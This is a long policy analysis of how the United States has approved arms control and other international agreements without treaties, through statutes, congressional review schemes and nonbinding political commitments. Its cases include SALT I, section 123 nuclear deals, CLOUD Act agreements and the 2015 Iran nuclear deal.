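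The judges' main difficulty was the lack of a usable test. The plaintiffs argued that "major and significant" agreements needed a two-thirds Senate vote, but did not explain how a court should recognise one. Tribe had proposed asking how far an agreement affects national or state sovereignty, but the judges found that unhelpful too, because even a simple tariff deal could qualify. They also worried about the consequences of striking down NAFTA. People in three countries had arranged their business around it since 1994, and a ruling against it could have called into question every other major commercial agreement of the previous half-century. No senator had claimed that the Senate alone had the right to approve NAFTA.

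The Eleventh Circuit limited its ruling to commercial agreements and relied on Congress's express power over foreign commerce. It denied that the political branches had "unfettered discretion" to bypass the Treaty Clause. The case therefore supports an arms control statute less strongly than a trade one, especially since the Senate has repeatedly claimed arms control for itself. A court might still refuse to intervene, as the Tenth Circuit did in 1977 when it declined to decide whether Carter needed the Senate's consent to return Hungary's crown jewels.

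### What the arms control statute allows

Congress has written a rule for arms control that dates back to 1961. Under section 2573(b) of title 22 of the U.S. Code, no official may use that chapter "or any other Act" to commit the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". The exceptions are commitments that the president makes by treaty and those that Congress authorises by "the enactment of further affirmative legislation".

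Because of the word "further", officials cannot find the authority in an existing general law and need a new statute that authorises the limits. But Congress did not rank the treaty above the statute, and the provision is strong evidence that both houses regard ordinary legislation as a lawful way to approve arms limits.

The prohibition leaves some gaps. It applies to action under a statute, so a president might argue that it does not cover an agreement based purely on constitutional powers. That would be a bold claim, since Congress plainly meant to stop presidents from agreeing to arms limits on their own. Congress also used the verb "obligate", which leaves room for promises that are not legally binding. And the provision does not define "armament", so it is unclear whether a limit on AI computing would count as an arms limit.

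### SALT I

Richard Nixon used the statute route for the first Soviet–American limits on offensive nuclear missiles. He and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences and had no fixed end date. The Interim Agreement was to last five years and essentially froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and in submarines.

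Secretary of State William Rogers advised Nixon to send the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses for approval by joint resolution, which has the force of a statute. In his letter, issued on 10 June (State Department 1972), he described the Interim Agreement as "limited in scope and time". It would apply only until the two countries negotiated a treaty with fuller limits.

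The House approved the resolution by 330 votes to 7 on 18 August, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566* (1972). The Senate took longer, and Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, objected that the agreement let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers. The administration replied that American technology made up for the difference. Jackson answered that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers". An account in the Congressional Record (1972) indicates that the administration accepted his reasoning only after the Foreign Relations Committee had sent the agreements to the floor without reservations. The Senate added his amendment, which urged the president not to accept lower limits than the Soviet Union's in any future treaty. The House agreed to the change by 308 votes to 4 on 25 September, according to Voteview.

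Nixon signed the resolution five days later in the White House's Treaty Room. In his *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement* (1972), he called the document an executive agreement. The agreement entered into force on 3 October.

SALT I is the best precedent for approving arms control by statute, and it shows that Congress can use its vote to shape later negotiations. It is a limited precedent, however, because under its own terms the Interim Agreement could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did, so the package still depended on two-thirds of the Senate. The House margins also suggest that Nixon was not using a statute to escape a hostile minority.

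The Interim Agreement also put no foreign inspectors on American soil, because each country used its own satellites and other equipment to check the other's compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. The freeze applied to weapons the government already controlled, so approving it did not require Congress to give anyone new powers over private companies.

### The Senate's claim to arms control

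Senators later tried to reserve this subject for treaties. In the mid-1970s the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on a resolution that agreements with significant political, military or economic commitments should be submitted to the Senate as treaties. Presidents did submit the major strategic arms agreements that followed SALT I, though not always willingly. During the debate on the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which cut Russian and American nuclear warheads, one senator recalled that the Bush administration had not wanted a treaty but that senators led by Jesse Helms had insisted on one. Vote Smart's *Moscow Treaty* reproduces the speech.

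The Senate has also strengthened the declarations it attaches to arms control treaties. In the 1990s it declared only "its intention to consider" agreements on significant arms limits as treaties, as in its resolution on START II, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia (Congressional Record, 1996). Its New START resolution of December 2010 declared that such agreements "may be made only" by treaty (Congressional Record, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation*, 2010).

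The 2010 wording is hard to reconcile with section 2573(b), which allows legislation as an alternative to a treaty. A declaration by one house cannot repeal a statute that both houses passed. The Senate also did not make the declaration a condition of its consent to New START. The resolution describes its conditions as "binding upon the President" but its declarations only as expressing the Senate's intent.

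The political effect could be larger. If 41 senators think an arms agreement should go to the Senate as a treaty, they can filibuster the statute that would approve it. Open resistance by the Senate would also remove one of the Eleventh Circuit's reasons for staying out of the NAFTA dispute. A president who sought a statute instead would probably be acting legally, but would need enough senators to accept losing their special role in approving treaties.

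### Nuclear cooperation agreements

Congress can also authorise a class of agreements in advance, set the conditions, and give itself time to object to each one. It has done this for civilian nuclear trade since the Cold War. The United States needs a framework agreement with another country under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act before American companies can export reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026).

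An agreement must normally meet nine nonproliferation criteria. For example, all nuclear material transferred under it must be subject to safeguards, meaning checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The president must also determine in writing that the agreement will promote American security and not pose an unreasonable risk to it. The administration sends Congress the text with an assessment of how it meets the criteria.

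Congress then has two review periods of 30 and 60 days. Only days of "continuous session" count, which excludes any recess of more than three days, so the 90 days can take longer on the calendar. An agreement that meets all the criteria takes effect after the 90 days unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The president can exempt an agreement from a criterion that would seriously harm nonproliferation efforts or endanger security, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, no section 123 agreement now in force has such an exemption.

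Those two votes differ greatly because the president can veto a resolution of disapproval, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Opponents must therefore find 67 senators and 290 representatives to stop an agreement under section 123, while a president needs 67 senators to make one under the Treaty Clause. Congress cannot avoid the president's veto by letting one chamber block an agreement, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that such an objection must pass both houses and go to the president like any other law.

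Donald Trump sent Congress a section 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia on 24 August 2026. The Arms Control Association (2026) argued that it fell short of the high nonproliferation standard the administration claimed for it. Members of both parties objected, and Republican senator John Kennedy said he was not comfortable with it. But the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* found it unclear whether opponents could pass a resolution, let alone override a veto.

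Conditions that Congress sets in advance can be more useful than the final vote. A 2019 law added one for countries without an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access to information and sites. The administration must explain to Congress why it wants to proceed, then wait 90 days before submitting the assessment that starts the review, according to Just Security. It filed its explanation for Saudi Arabia around 24 November 2025, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. The rule forced the administration to disclose part of its plan early but did not stop the agreement.

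### CLOUD Act agreements

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, applies a similar design to electronic evidence. Before Congress passed it in 2018, federal law generally barred American technology companies from giving the contents of customers' messages to a foreign government. Foreign police had to ask the Justice Department for help, and an American judge had to approve a warrant. Under a CLOUD Act agreement, the police can send their orders directly to the company.

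The attorney general, with the agreement of the secretary of state, must certify that the other country's law robustly protects privacy and civil liberties. The foreign government may seek data only to investigate or prevent serious crime, and each order must name a specific person, account or similar target. The orders may not target Americans or anyone located in the United States. A judge or other independent authority in the foreign country must be able to review them. The foreign government must also give the United States reciprocal access to data and accept periodic reviews of how it uses the agreement.

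A new agreement cannot take effect until at least 180 days after the attorney general notifies Congress, which can block it by joint resolution. The attorney general must renew the certification every five years, and courts cannot review the certification. Britain signed the first agreement in 2019 and Australia the second in 2021, and both are in force. The 2015 law on Iran's nuclear programme also created a review period, but for a single negotiation already under way.

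Congress had to change domestic law for CLOUD Act agreements to work. The statute removed the ban on disclosure, so a company can answer a qualifying foreign order without breaking American law, but it did not make the order enforceable in American courts. If a company refuses, the foreign government must rely on its own law to compel it. The agreement also gives foreign officials no right to enter the company's buildings.

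## What does a nonbinding political commitment do, if it does not bind?

A president who lacks the votes for a treaty or a statute, and has no authority to make a binding agreement alone, can still make a political commitment. A government that breaks one does not violate international law, so it owes the other side no reparations. The commitment also does not become American law. Governments have still sometimes kept such commitments for years, including commitments about nuclear weapons.

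### Telling the two apart

American lawyers look mainly at what the governments intended. The State Department's rules, which appear in eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), set four conditions for a binding agreement:

1. The parties are states, state agencies or intergovernmental organisations, and they intend to create obligations under international law.
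2. The undertaking is significant.
3. The terms are specific enough for someone to judge whether each side has performed.
4. There are at least two parties, since a purely unilateral promise is not an agreement.

Form matters less, though a missing signature or start date may suggest that the parties did not intend to create a legal duty. A document's title never settles whether it is binding. For example, only some memoranda of understanding are binding. In doubtful cases, the State Department's treaty lawyers decide.

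Many nonbinding documents state that they create no legal obligations. When a document doesn't, readers have to infer from its wording and context whether it is meant to bind, so the State Department advises negotiators to avoid treaty vocabulary. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) collected more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements made by US agencies and counted how often the discouraged words appeared.

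| Wording to avoid | Suggested alternative | All the agreements | Those that say they are nonbinding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "shall" | "should", "intend to" or "expect to" | 45% | 31% |
| "agree" | the same | 32% | 20% |
| "undertake" | the same | 12% | 9% |
| "parties" | "participants" | 44% | 36% |
| "enter into force" | "come into operation" | 19% | 2% |

Officials clearly ignore much of the advice. That does little harm when the document expressly says it is nonbinding, but more than half of the agreements without such a disclaimer use "shall".

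Lawyers also look at the final clauses, which say when an agreement starts, how the parties can amend it and how they can leave. Binding agreements usually have them, but Bradley and colleagues found a termination or withdrawal clause in 84 per cent of the expressly nonbinding agreements and only 51 per cent of the rest. Such a clause is therefore weak evidence that an agreement binds.

Whether a commitment is legally binding can depend on a single verb. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is binding in part, but its provision on developed countries' emissions targets uses "should". Barack Obama would have found it much harder to join without Congress if the word had been "shall".

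Governments sometimes disagree about whether a document they signed is binding. In the 1990s the United States considered certain defence memoranda binding, while Australia, Canada and Britain considered them political. The United States and Mexico later disagreed about a 2019 migration deal. The State Department has reported the June 2026 memorandum with Iran as nonbinding, though *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, had earlier found the text ambiguous.

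Some lawyers would disregard the parties' stated intentions and judge an agreement objectively by its text, subject and context. The International Court of Justice came close to this approach in 1994. It held that Qatar and Bahrain had made a binding agreement when their foreign ministers signed the minutes of a meeting, even though Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to make one. A president who wants a purely political commitment would be unwise to rely on stating that intention afterwards.

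### How common they are

Nobody had a reliable count of American nonbinding agreements before the 2023 study, because no central collection existed. The three law professors found substantial online collections at only 11 of the 82 agencies and offices they examined. They filed 23 requests under the Freedom of Information Act and sued the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security for more records. They also gathered over 800 joint statements and communiqués, the texts that governments issue after high-level meetings.

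The formal agreements came from 34 agencies, and most concern routine business. About 57 per cent provide for cooperation between regulators and 53 per cent for exchanging information. One with Canada, for example, deals with smuggled alcohol and tobacco. Inspections appear in 20 per cent. The researchers identified these agreements by searching for terms related to inspections, so the figure shows that inspections are an ordinary subject, but not how often foreign inspectors entered American sites.

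Binding executive agreements have meanwhile become rarer. The State Department's published series lists 102 for 2016 and 62 for 2022. By 2016 the nonbinding documents in the researchers' incomplete collection were beginning to outnumber the binding ones. Some of the apparent growth in nonbinding agreements may come from poor records, since agencies are less likely to have digitised older ones. But nearly all the officials interviewed said their agencies were using the nonbinding form more, and most of the foreign experts surveyed reported the same trend at home. The growth is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The Defense Department alone identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements but had handed over only several hundred when the study went to press.

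### Why choose a weaker promise?

The most obvious attraction of a nonbinding commitment for American presidents is that it avoids a vote. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

The process inside the government is also quicker. A Federal Trade Commission official told Bradley and colleagues that the agency clears a draft with the State Department by email, and that the department may just ask it to replace "shall" with "intend to". Foreign agencies often have the same incentive. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission official said that her counterparts in Canada, Australia and India can sign only nonbinding arrangements at agency level, and that a binding one can take years.

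A political commitment is easier to leave than a binding one, which helps an agency that is unsure whether it can perform. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, prefers nonbinding agreements because Congress might cut a project's funding.

Nonbinding commitments can also allow secrecy. As part of the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States privately promised the Soviet Union that it would remove nuclear missiles from Turkey. Both governments kept the promise secret, which they could not have done with a published treaty. Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on cybersecurity in 2015. The White House announced it in a fact sheet, but the underlying agreement was still undisclosed eight years later.

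The disadvantage of a nonbinding commitment is that the other side has less reason to believe it. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argued that governments use treaties to make their promises more credible, by staking the nation's reputation on keeping them. Informal agreements have a more ambiguous status, which is why governments find them useful. George W. Bush first proposed a nonbinding arrangement for the warhead cuts that became the 2002 Moscow Treaty, but Vladimir Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to make sure the United States was firmly committed.

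Legal form is a poor guide to how demanding a commitment is. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguished an agreement's legal status from the depth of the policy changes it requires and from its arrangements for monitoring and punishing violations. These vary separately, so a nonbinding document that requires large changes and sets up detailed inspections can be more demanding than a treaty that obliges its members to do only what they were already doing.

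### Why governments keep promises that do not bind them

Few institutions can enforce international law, so governments comply with many binding agreements for reasons that also apply to nonbinding political ones. The simplest reason is reciprocity. In 2009, the United States and China made a nonbinding agreement to research energy-efficient buildings together. If either country stopped contributing or sharing its results, the other could do the same.

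This works less well when one side has to perform first. A government that pays a large sum today for work next year would normally want a binding contract. Breaking the exchange into small steps reduces the risk. In 1997, for example, the Pentagon pledged $10 million over four years to help Russia modify reactors that produced plutonium. It raised the figure to $51 million the following year and to $80.8 million in 2000. Bradley and colleagues argue that a nonbinding agreement may work as well as a binding one for short, repeated arrangements like this.

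Breaking a promise can have nonlegal consequences. In February 2020, the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its forces from Afghanistan by 1 May 2021. The deadline later became 31 August, and Joe Biden, who had inherited the agreement, kept to the new deadline. He said the agreement had protected Americans during the withdrawal and that the Taliban would probably have attacked US troops if they had stayed longer.

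Reputation matters too, but it is harder to measure. A government that often breaks its word may find fewer partners for later agreements. The damage is probably smaller when the government openly declined to make a legal promise, as Lipson's argument implies.

A political commitment can also lead to binding law. Regulators wrote the nonbinding Basel Accords on bank safety into national banking rules. Congress passed the Clean Diamond Trade Act to carry out the Kimberley Process, a nonbinding scheme to keep diamonds that finance wars out of world trade. Importers must obey the act, although the United States has no international legal duty to keep it in force.

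### Arms limits without a treaty in force

The SALT I Interim Agreement, which Congress had approved by joint resolution, expired on 3 October 1977, before negotiators had finished its successor. In late September the United States declared that it intended to do nothing inconsistent with the agreement's limits, provided the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. The Soviet Union issued a parallel statement, and neither government signed anything.

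The method also avoided another vote in Congress. Jimmy Carter's administration argued that a statement of policy did not "obligate" the United States, so the 1961 arms control statute did not apply. The distinction is weak, because two conditional promises made days apart look much like a bargain. The State Department's current rules direct officials to check whether an apparently unilateral promise is part of a larger exchange.

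The restraint continued after the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979. The Senate never voted on the treaty, but Ronald Reagan adopted a policy of not undercutting the existing agreements if Moscow did the same. The Soviet Union retired older missile submarines as it built new ones. Reagan abandoned the policy in 1986, accusing the Soviet government of violations, and the United States exceeded one of the SALT II ceilings that November. Conditions had favoured restraint because each country could use satellites to count most of the launchers covered by the limits.

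The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives went further with much less verification. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He did not make this conditional on a Soviet reply. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

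Bush reported in July 1992 that the American withdrawals were complete. By then Russia had also brought the Soviet Union's tactical warheads back from the other former republics. No treaty of that period moved so many weapons so quickly. But the initiatives did not provide for inspections or detailed data exchanges, and satellites cannot count warheads in a storage bunker. American officials complained for years that Russia had not shown whether it had destroyed everything it promised to.

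The initiatives are good evidence that two governments can act fast on political promises when both want the same result. Bush feared that the collapsing Soviet state would lose control of its smaller weapons, and Gorbachev had little reason to keep them scattered. Because both leaders wanted the cuts, the initiatives provide little evidence that a government will make cuts it dislikes. Nobody can say exactly how well Russia complied.

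Vladimir Putin proposed in September 2025 that Russia and the United States keep observing New START's central limits, including 1,550 deployed warheads each, for a year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump told reporters that this sounded like a good idea, but he had not formally accepted the proposal when the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. He called that day for a new treaty instead. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the following week that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

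Putin offered to stay under New START's limits, but his offer did not include a means of checking compliance. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Each country can still count the other's missile silos and submarines from space, but it cannot see how many warheads are on each missile, which inspectors used to check on site.

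### Does the president need anyone's permission?

The Constitution does not mention nonbinding agreements, and neither the Supreme Court nor the Office of Legal Counsel has said how far the president's power to make them extends. The executive branch claims it can make them on almost any subject. According to the Congressional Research Service, at least one federal appeals court has accepted that Article II allows nonbinding commitments to foreign companies, provided they are consistent with the president's domestic powers.

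Defenders of broad presidential power argue that, to conduct diplomacy, a president must be able to tell other governments what the United States plans to do, and they must be able to answer. Bradley and colleagues place everything from a casual email to a long text signed by heads of state on one spectrum of diplomatic communication, all within the president's authority. On this view, the Senate loses nothing, because the next president can drop the policy without breaking the law.

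Duncan Hollis and Joshua Newcomer challenged that conclusion in a 2009 article on political commitments and the Constitution. They argued that such commitments can serve many of the same purposes as treaties, since officials regularly adjust American policy to fit them, and that their lack of legal force should not by itself exempt them from constitutional limits or congressional oversight. Their argument has more weight now that presidents have used such commitments for some of their most important agreements.

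Michael Ramsey concluded in 2016 that the Constitution's text and past practice appear to permit nonbinding agreements, but that the president has a constitutional duty to make them unequivocally nonbinding. Otherwise, another government could reasonably claim that the United States had accepted a legal obligation that neither the Senate nor Congress as a whole had approved.

Ramsey's condition is the most convincing answer. It leaves presidents free to conduct diplomacy but stops them from using vague drafting to make a binding agreement without authority. Calling a promise political still does not give a president any domestic power that Congress has not granted. Obama could promise emissions cuts in Paris because existing statutes already let his agencies regulate emissions.

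### What Congress gets to see

For half a century Congress had no general right to see these commitments, because the Case-Zablocki Act covered only binding agreements. The State Department originally had to report those within 60 days after they took effect. Hathaway and colleagues showed in 2020 that even for binding agreements, reports arrived late with thin legal explanations, and the department published fewer than half of the agreements it reported. Bradley notes that Hathaway and colleagues also identified the exclusion of nonbinding agreements as a potentially large loophole.

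Congress responded in December 2022 by amending the original act, which the Congressional Record (2022) describes as "highly-limited and long-outdated". Since 19 September 2023 the State Department has had to send Congress a monthly list of new agreements, with the text of each and a detailed statement of its legal authority. The department must also publish most of the agreements within 120 days of their taking effect.

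The duty now extends to a nonbinding instrument if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests the instrument in writing. To judge its impact, officials consider, among other things, whether it affects the rights of people in the United States, imposes costs on the budget or requires a change in American law. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee made a written request in April 2025 to obtain the arrangements for detaining deportees in El Salvador, and the department included the diplomatic notes in its report the next month.

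The amendments exclude any nonbinding instrument that officials make or carry out under authorities used by the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The exclusion appears to apply even if a committee leader asks for the text. A pledge about nuclear deployments could therefore be exempt from reporting if the Pentagon carried it out under its own authority.

GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), the first official audit, covered October 2023 to March 2025. The State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments in that period, of which 88 were nonbinding. Ninety of the 311 reached Congress late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. Nonbinding instruments were late slightly less often than binding agreements, at 25 per cent against 30 per cent.

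GAO was more concerned that the State Department might be missing some nonbinding instruments. The department asks other agencies for these instruments every month but tells them to reply only if they have one. If an agency doesn't reply, the department cannot tell whether it had nothing to report or ignored the request. The department also cited Article II as the legal authority for every instrument without first asking agencies for the authority behind each one.

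Hollis (2026) says in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that compliance has worsened since the audit period ended. He is a former State Department treaty lawyer, but he wrote the article for Lawfare, whose publisher is suing the department over missing and late documents. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge let most of that case proceed, ruling that the publisher could sue because the act entitles the public to the information.

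Even if agencies complied fully with the amended act, Congress would receive only information, because the act gives neither house a vote on a nonbinding instrument. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that transparency is not the same as consent. Under State Department rules, an agency's failure to report an instrument also has no effect on the instrument's status.

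## How was the 2015 Iran deal built without a treaty?

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Iran finished negotiating it in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Neither the Senate nor Congress as a whole approved it.

The deal was only a political commitment, but it could work because the negotiators tied it to legal powers that required no new vote in Congress. American statutes already let the president waive sanctions, Iran already had a binding agreement with international inspectors, and the United Nations Security Council could lift its own sanctions.

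### A text that nobody signed

The full text of the JCPOA is annexed to UN Security Council *Resolution 2231 (2015)*. The negotiators introduced their list of promises with the words "will take the following voluntary measures". Nobody signed the document, and it had no ratification clause. But it had a start date, a dispute procedure and a promise to act in good faith, all common in binding agreements. Some lawyers have questioned whether it was purely political.

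Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, asked the State Department why the copy of the JCPOA it had sent to Congress had no signatures. The department replied in November 2015 that the JCPOA "is not a treaty or an executive agreement, and is not a signed document" (Weybrecht, *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, 2015). It said the deal's success would depend on verification and on Iran knowing that the United States could reimpose sanctions, not on whether the text was binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) notes that the Trump administration also treated the deal as nonbinding.

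### Lifting sanctions without a new law

US primary sanctions on Iran stop Americans from doing business there, while secondary sanctions penalise foreigners who do. The American promises in the JCPOA mostly concerned secondary sanctions.

Presidents had imposed some of the sanctions on Iran by executive order, so Obama could revoke them the same way. On 16 January 2016, he revoked all or part of five orders. Congress had imposed other sanctions by statute but let the president waive them for periods of between 120 days and a year. Obama issued the first waivers the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*.

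Under American law, the deal's sanctions relief was reversible. The United States promised only to "cease the application" of its sanctions, while the European Union promised to "terminate" its sanctions regulations. The American statutes remained law, and a president could bring the sanctions back by letting a waiver expire. Ed Royce, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, nonetheless complained that Iran was getting permanent relief in return for temporary nuclear limits.

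Obama was in effect telling Iran how he would use discretion that Congress had given him. As Weybrecht pointed out, Obama's successor would have the same discretion and could make the opposite choice. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which Congress passed in May 2015, delayed the waivers during a review period but did not change the underlying powers.

The negotiators also postponed some votes they could not avoid. In October 2023, eight years into the deal, the American administration was to "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate" to end certain statutory sanctions, and Iran's government was to ask its parliament to ratify the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections. Neither government could promise how its legislature would vote. Secretary of State John Kerry told Royce's committee that if Congress refused to lift the sanctions, Iran would be free to break the agreement.

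State governments had their own sanctions on Iran. The Obama administration promised to "actively encourage" state officials to take the new federal policy into account, much as Bill Clinton had promised Germany over Holocaust-era insurance claims. Ron DeSantis, then a Florida congressman, asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether the deal's not being a treaty meant states could keep their sanctions. Kerry said they could, but that the administration would urge them not to interfere if Iran complied.

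### What Resolution 2231 made binding

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2231 unanimously on 20 July 2015, six days after the negotiators finished. Royce objected that Russia and China had voted on the deal before Congress had. Kerry answered that America's allies had wanted to start at once, but that he had persuaded them to wait 90 days so that Congress could finish its review.

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states must carry out the Security Council's decisions, but its recommendations are generally not binding. Whether a provision of the resolution is binding therefore depends largely on its verbs.

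| Wording | What it covers | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Endorses" and "urges" | The JCPOA as a whole | Probably not |
| "Calls upon" | Supporting the deal and not undermining it | Disputed |
| "Decides, acting under Article 41" | Ending the earlier UN sanctions, keeping some restrictions for a fixed time, and restoring the sanctions if the deal failed | Yes |

The words "calls upon" are the best basis for arguing that the United States had a legal duty to keep its sanctions lifted. In 1971 the International Court of Justice held that a Security Council resolution calling upon states to avoid dealings with South Africa was binding, but it relied on the history behind that resolution and set no general rule about the phrase. In a document published by the United Nations (2025), supporters of a binding reading argue that the council made the whole JCPOA binding by endorsing it unconditionally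 and attaching it to the resolution.

The Congressional Research Service found no clear answer to whether the UN Security Council resolution endorsing the deal made it legally binding. The resolution probably left the deal voluntary. In one paragraph, the council decided that states "shall comply" with some restrictions and "are called upon to comply" with others, a distinction that would be pointless if both phrases created a duty. The council also endorsed a text that described its own measures as voluntary, and endorsing a voluntary measure does not obviously make it compulsory.

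Even a binding resolution would have done little to restrain a president at home. American lawyers generally regard Security Council resolutions as non-self-executing, and the council could not renew an American sanctions waiver.

The clearest legal innovation was a procedure for restoring the old UN sanctions, which diplomats called snapback:

1. A participant that thought another was breaking the deal would take the complaint to the Joint Commission, a committee of all the parties. The issue could then go to foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both. This stage would take up to 35 days unless the parties agreed to extend it.
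2. If the complaint was still unresolved, the participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", a term that neither the deal nor the resolution defined.
3. The council would have 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the council's president had to.
4. If the council did not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions would return automatically.

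Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can usually veto sanctions. Under the Iran deal, the Council would instead vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a veto would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France or the United States could restore them alone, and neither Russia nor China could stop it. This power would expire on 18 October 2025.

The snapback procedure offered Iran no protection if the United States broke its promises. Iran could technically start the procedure, but that would only have restored sanctions on Iran itself. Its practical remedy was to stop keeping its commitments, and the deal's text included its warning that it would do so if the sanctions returned.

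### Where the inspectors got their authority

The IAEA inspected Iran's nuclear program. It had worked in Iran for decades before the JCPOA, and only part of its authority came from the deal.

| Source of authority | Legal status | What it added | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement | Binding, with no end date | Checks on declared nuclear material, and authority to look for undeclared material | Still binding in February 2026 |
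| The Additional Protocol | Signed in 2003 but not ratified; Iran promised to apply it provisionally | More information and wider access to nuclear-related sites | Iran stopped applying it in February 2021 |
| Extra access under the JCPOA | Political commitment | Monitoring of uranium ore, centrifuge parts and enrichment plants, and a deadline for settling disputes over access | The monitoring has ended |

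The safeguards agreement follows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iran ratified in 1970. Iran had applied the Additional Protocol once before, but stopped in 2006. Kerry overstated Iran's promise when he told the House committee that Iran had agreed to ratify the protocol. The text committed Iran's government only to seek ratification.

The JCPOA gave inspectors additional access, including daily visits to the Natanz enrichment plant on request for 15 years. They could monitor key centrifuge components for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25. Iran also agreed to accept electronic seals and automated measurements, give inspectors long-term visas, and raise the number of approved inspectors to between 130 and 150.

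If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at an undeclared site, it would first ask Iran to explain. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the IAEA could request access. The two sides then had 14 days to agree on how to settle the matter. If they could not agree, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran had three more to do it. A decision needed the votes of only five of the commission's eight members, so the United States, the three European countries and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

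Members of both parties thought 24 days was too long. Brendan Boyle, a Democratic congressman, cited a former IAEA deputy director's view that Iran could hide work on bomb triggers or uranium components in that time. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz replied that work with nuclear material usually leaves traces that inspectors can find, even in microscopic amounts. He conceded that weapons experiments without nuclear material were easier to hide. The criticism was therefore much stronger for weapon design than for enrichment.

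Congress also could not read the IAEA's separate confidential arrangement with Iran about past work at Parchin, a military site. Moniz said he had received only an oral briefing on it and that, to his knowledge, nobody in the US government had a copy.

All these inspections took place in Iran. The JCPOA gave inspectors no new right to enter American sites. The United States did not have to declare any facilities, and American companies did not have to admit anyone. Besides easing sanctions, the United States had to allow sales of passenger aircraft to Iran and imports of Iranian carpets and food. Obama could do all of this with his existing powers over trade and sanctions. The deal is therefore good evidence that a president can secure inspections of another country without Congress, but it provides very little evidence about whether he could open American sites to inspection that way.

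### Why Obama chose a political commitment

At a July 2015 hearing, published as the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2015), Secretary of State John Kerry gave more than one reason for avoiding the treaty process. He first complained that treaties could no longer pass, citing the disability rights convention, which he had championed in the Senate. When Lee Zeldin, a Republican congressman, pressed him later that day, Kerry said there were "a lot of other reasons". He said that the United States had no diplomatic relations with Iran, that the negotiations involved many other governments, and that a political agreement had seemed the easiest way to get a deal with enough leverage and accountability.

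The lack of Senate votes was a real obstacle, already documented in writing by the time Kerry testified. The other reasons are less convincing. The United States had concluded the Algiers Accords with Iran in 1981 without diplomatic relations, and it has joined many treaties with more than seven parties.

In March 2015, during the talks, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators published *An Open Letter to the Leaders of the Islamic Republic of Iran*. They said they would regard any deal without congressional approval as an agreement between Obama and Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. They warned that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen" and that many of them would still be in office after Obama left.

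According to *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders* (Rome, 2015), only seven Republican senators did not sign the letter. Even if all seven had joined every Democrat and independent in supporting a deal, it would have had only 53 votes, 14 short of approving a treaty and seven short of ending a filibuster against a statute. Some signatories might have changed their minds once they saw the terms, but Obama had little reason to count on it.

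Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called the letter a "propaganda ploy" and said that a future administration that revoked an agreement this way would commit a "blatant violation of international law". That would have been a good answer if the two governments had made a binding agreement. But the senators were largely right, because the deal reached four months later was only a political commitment.

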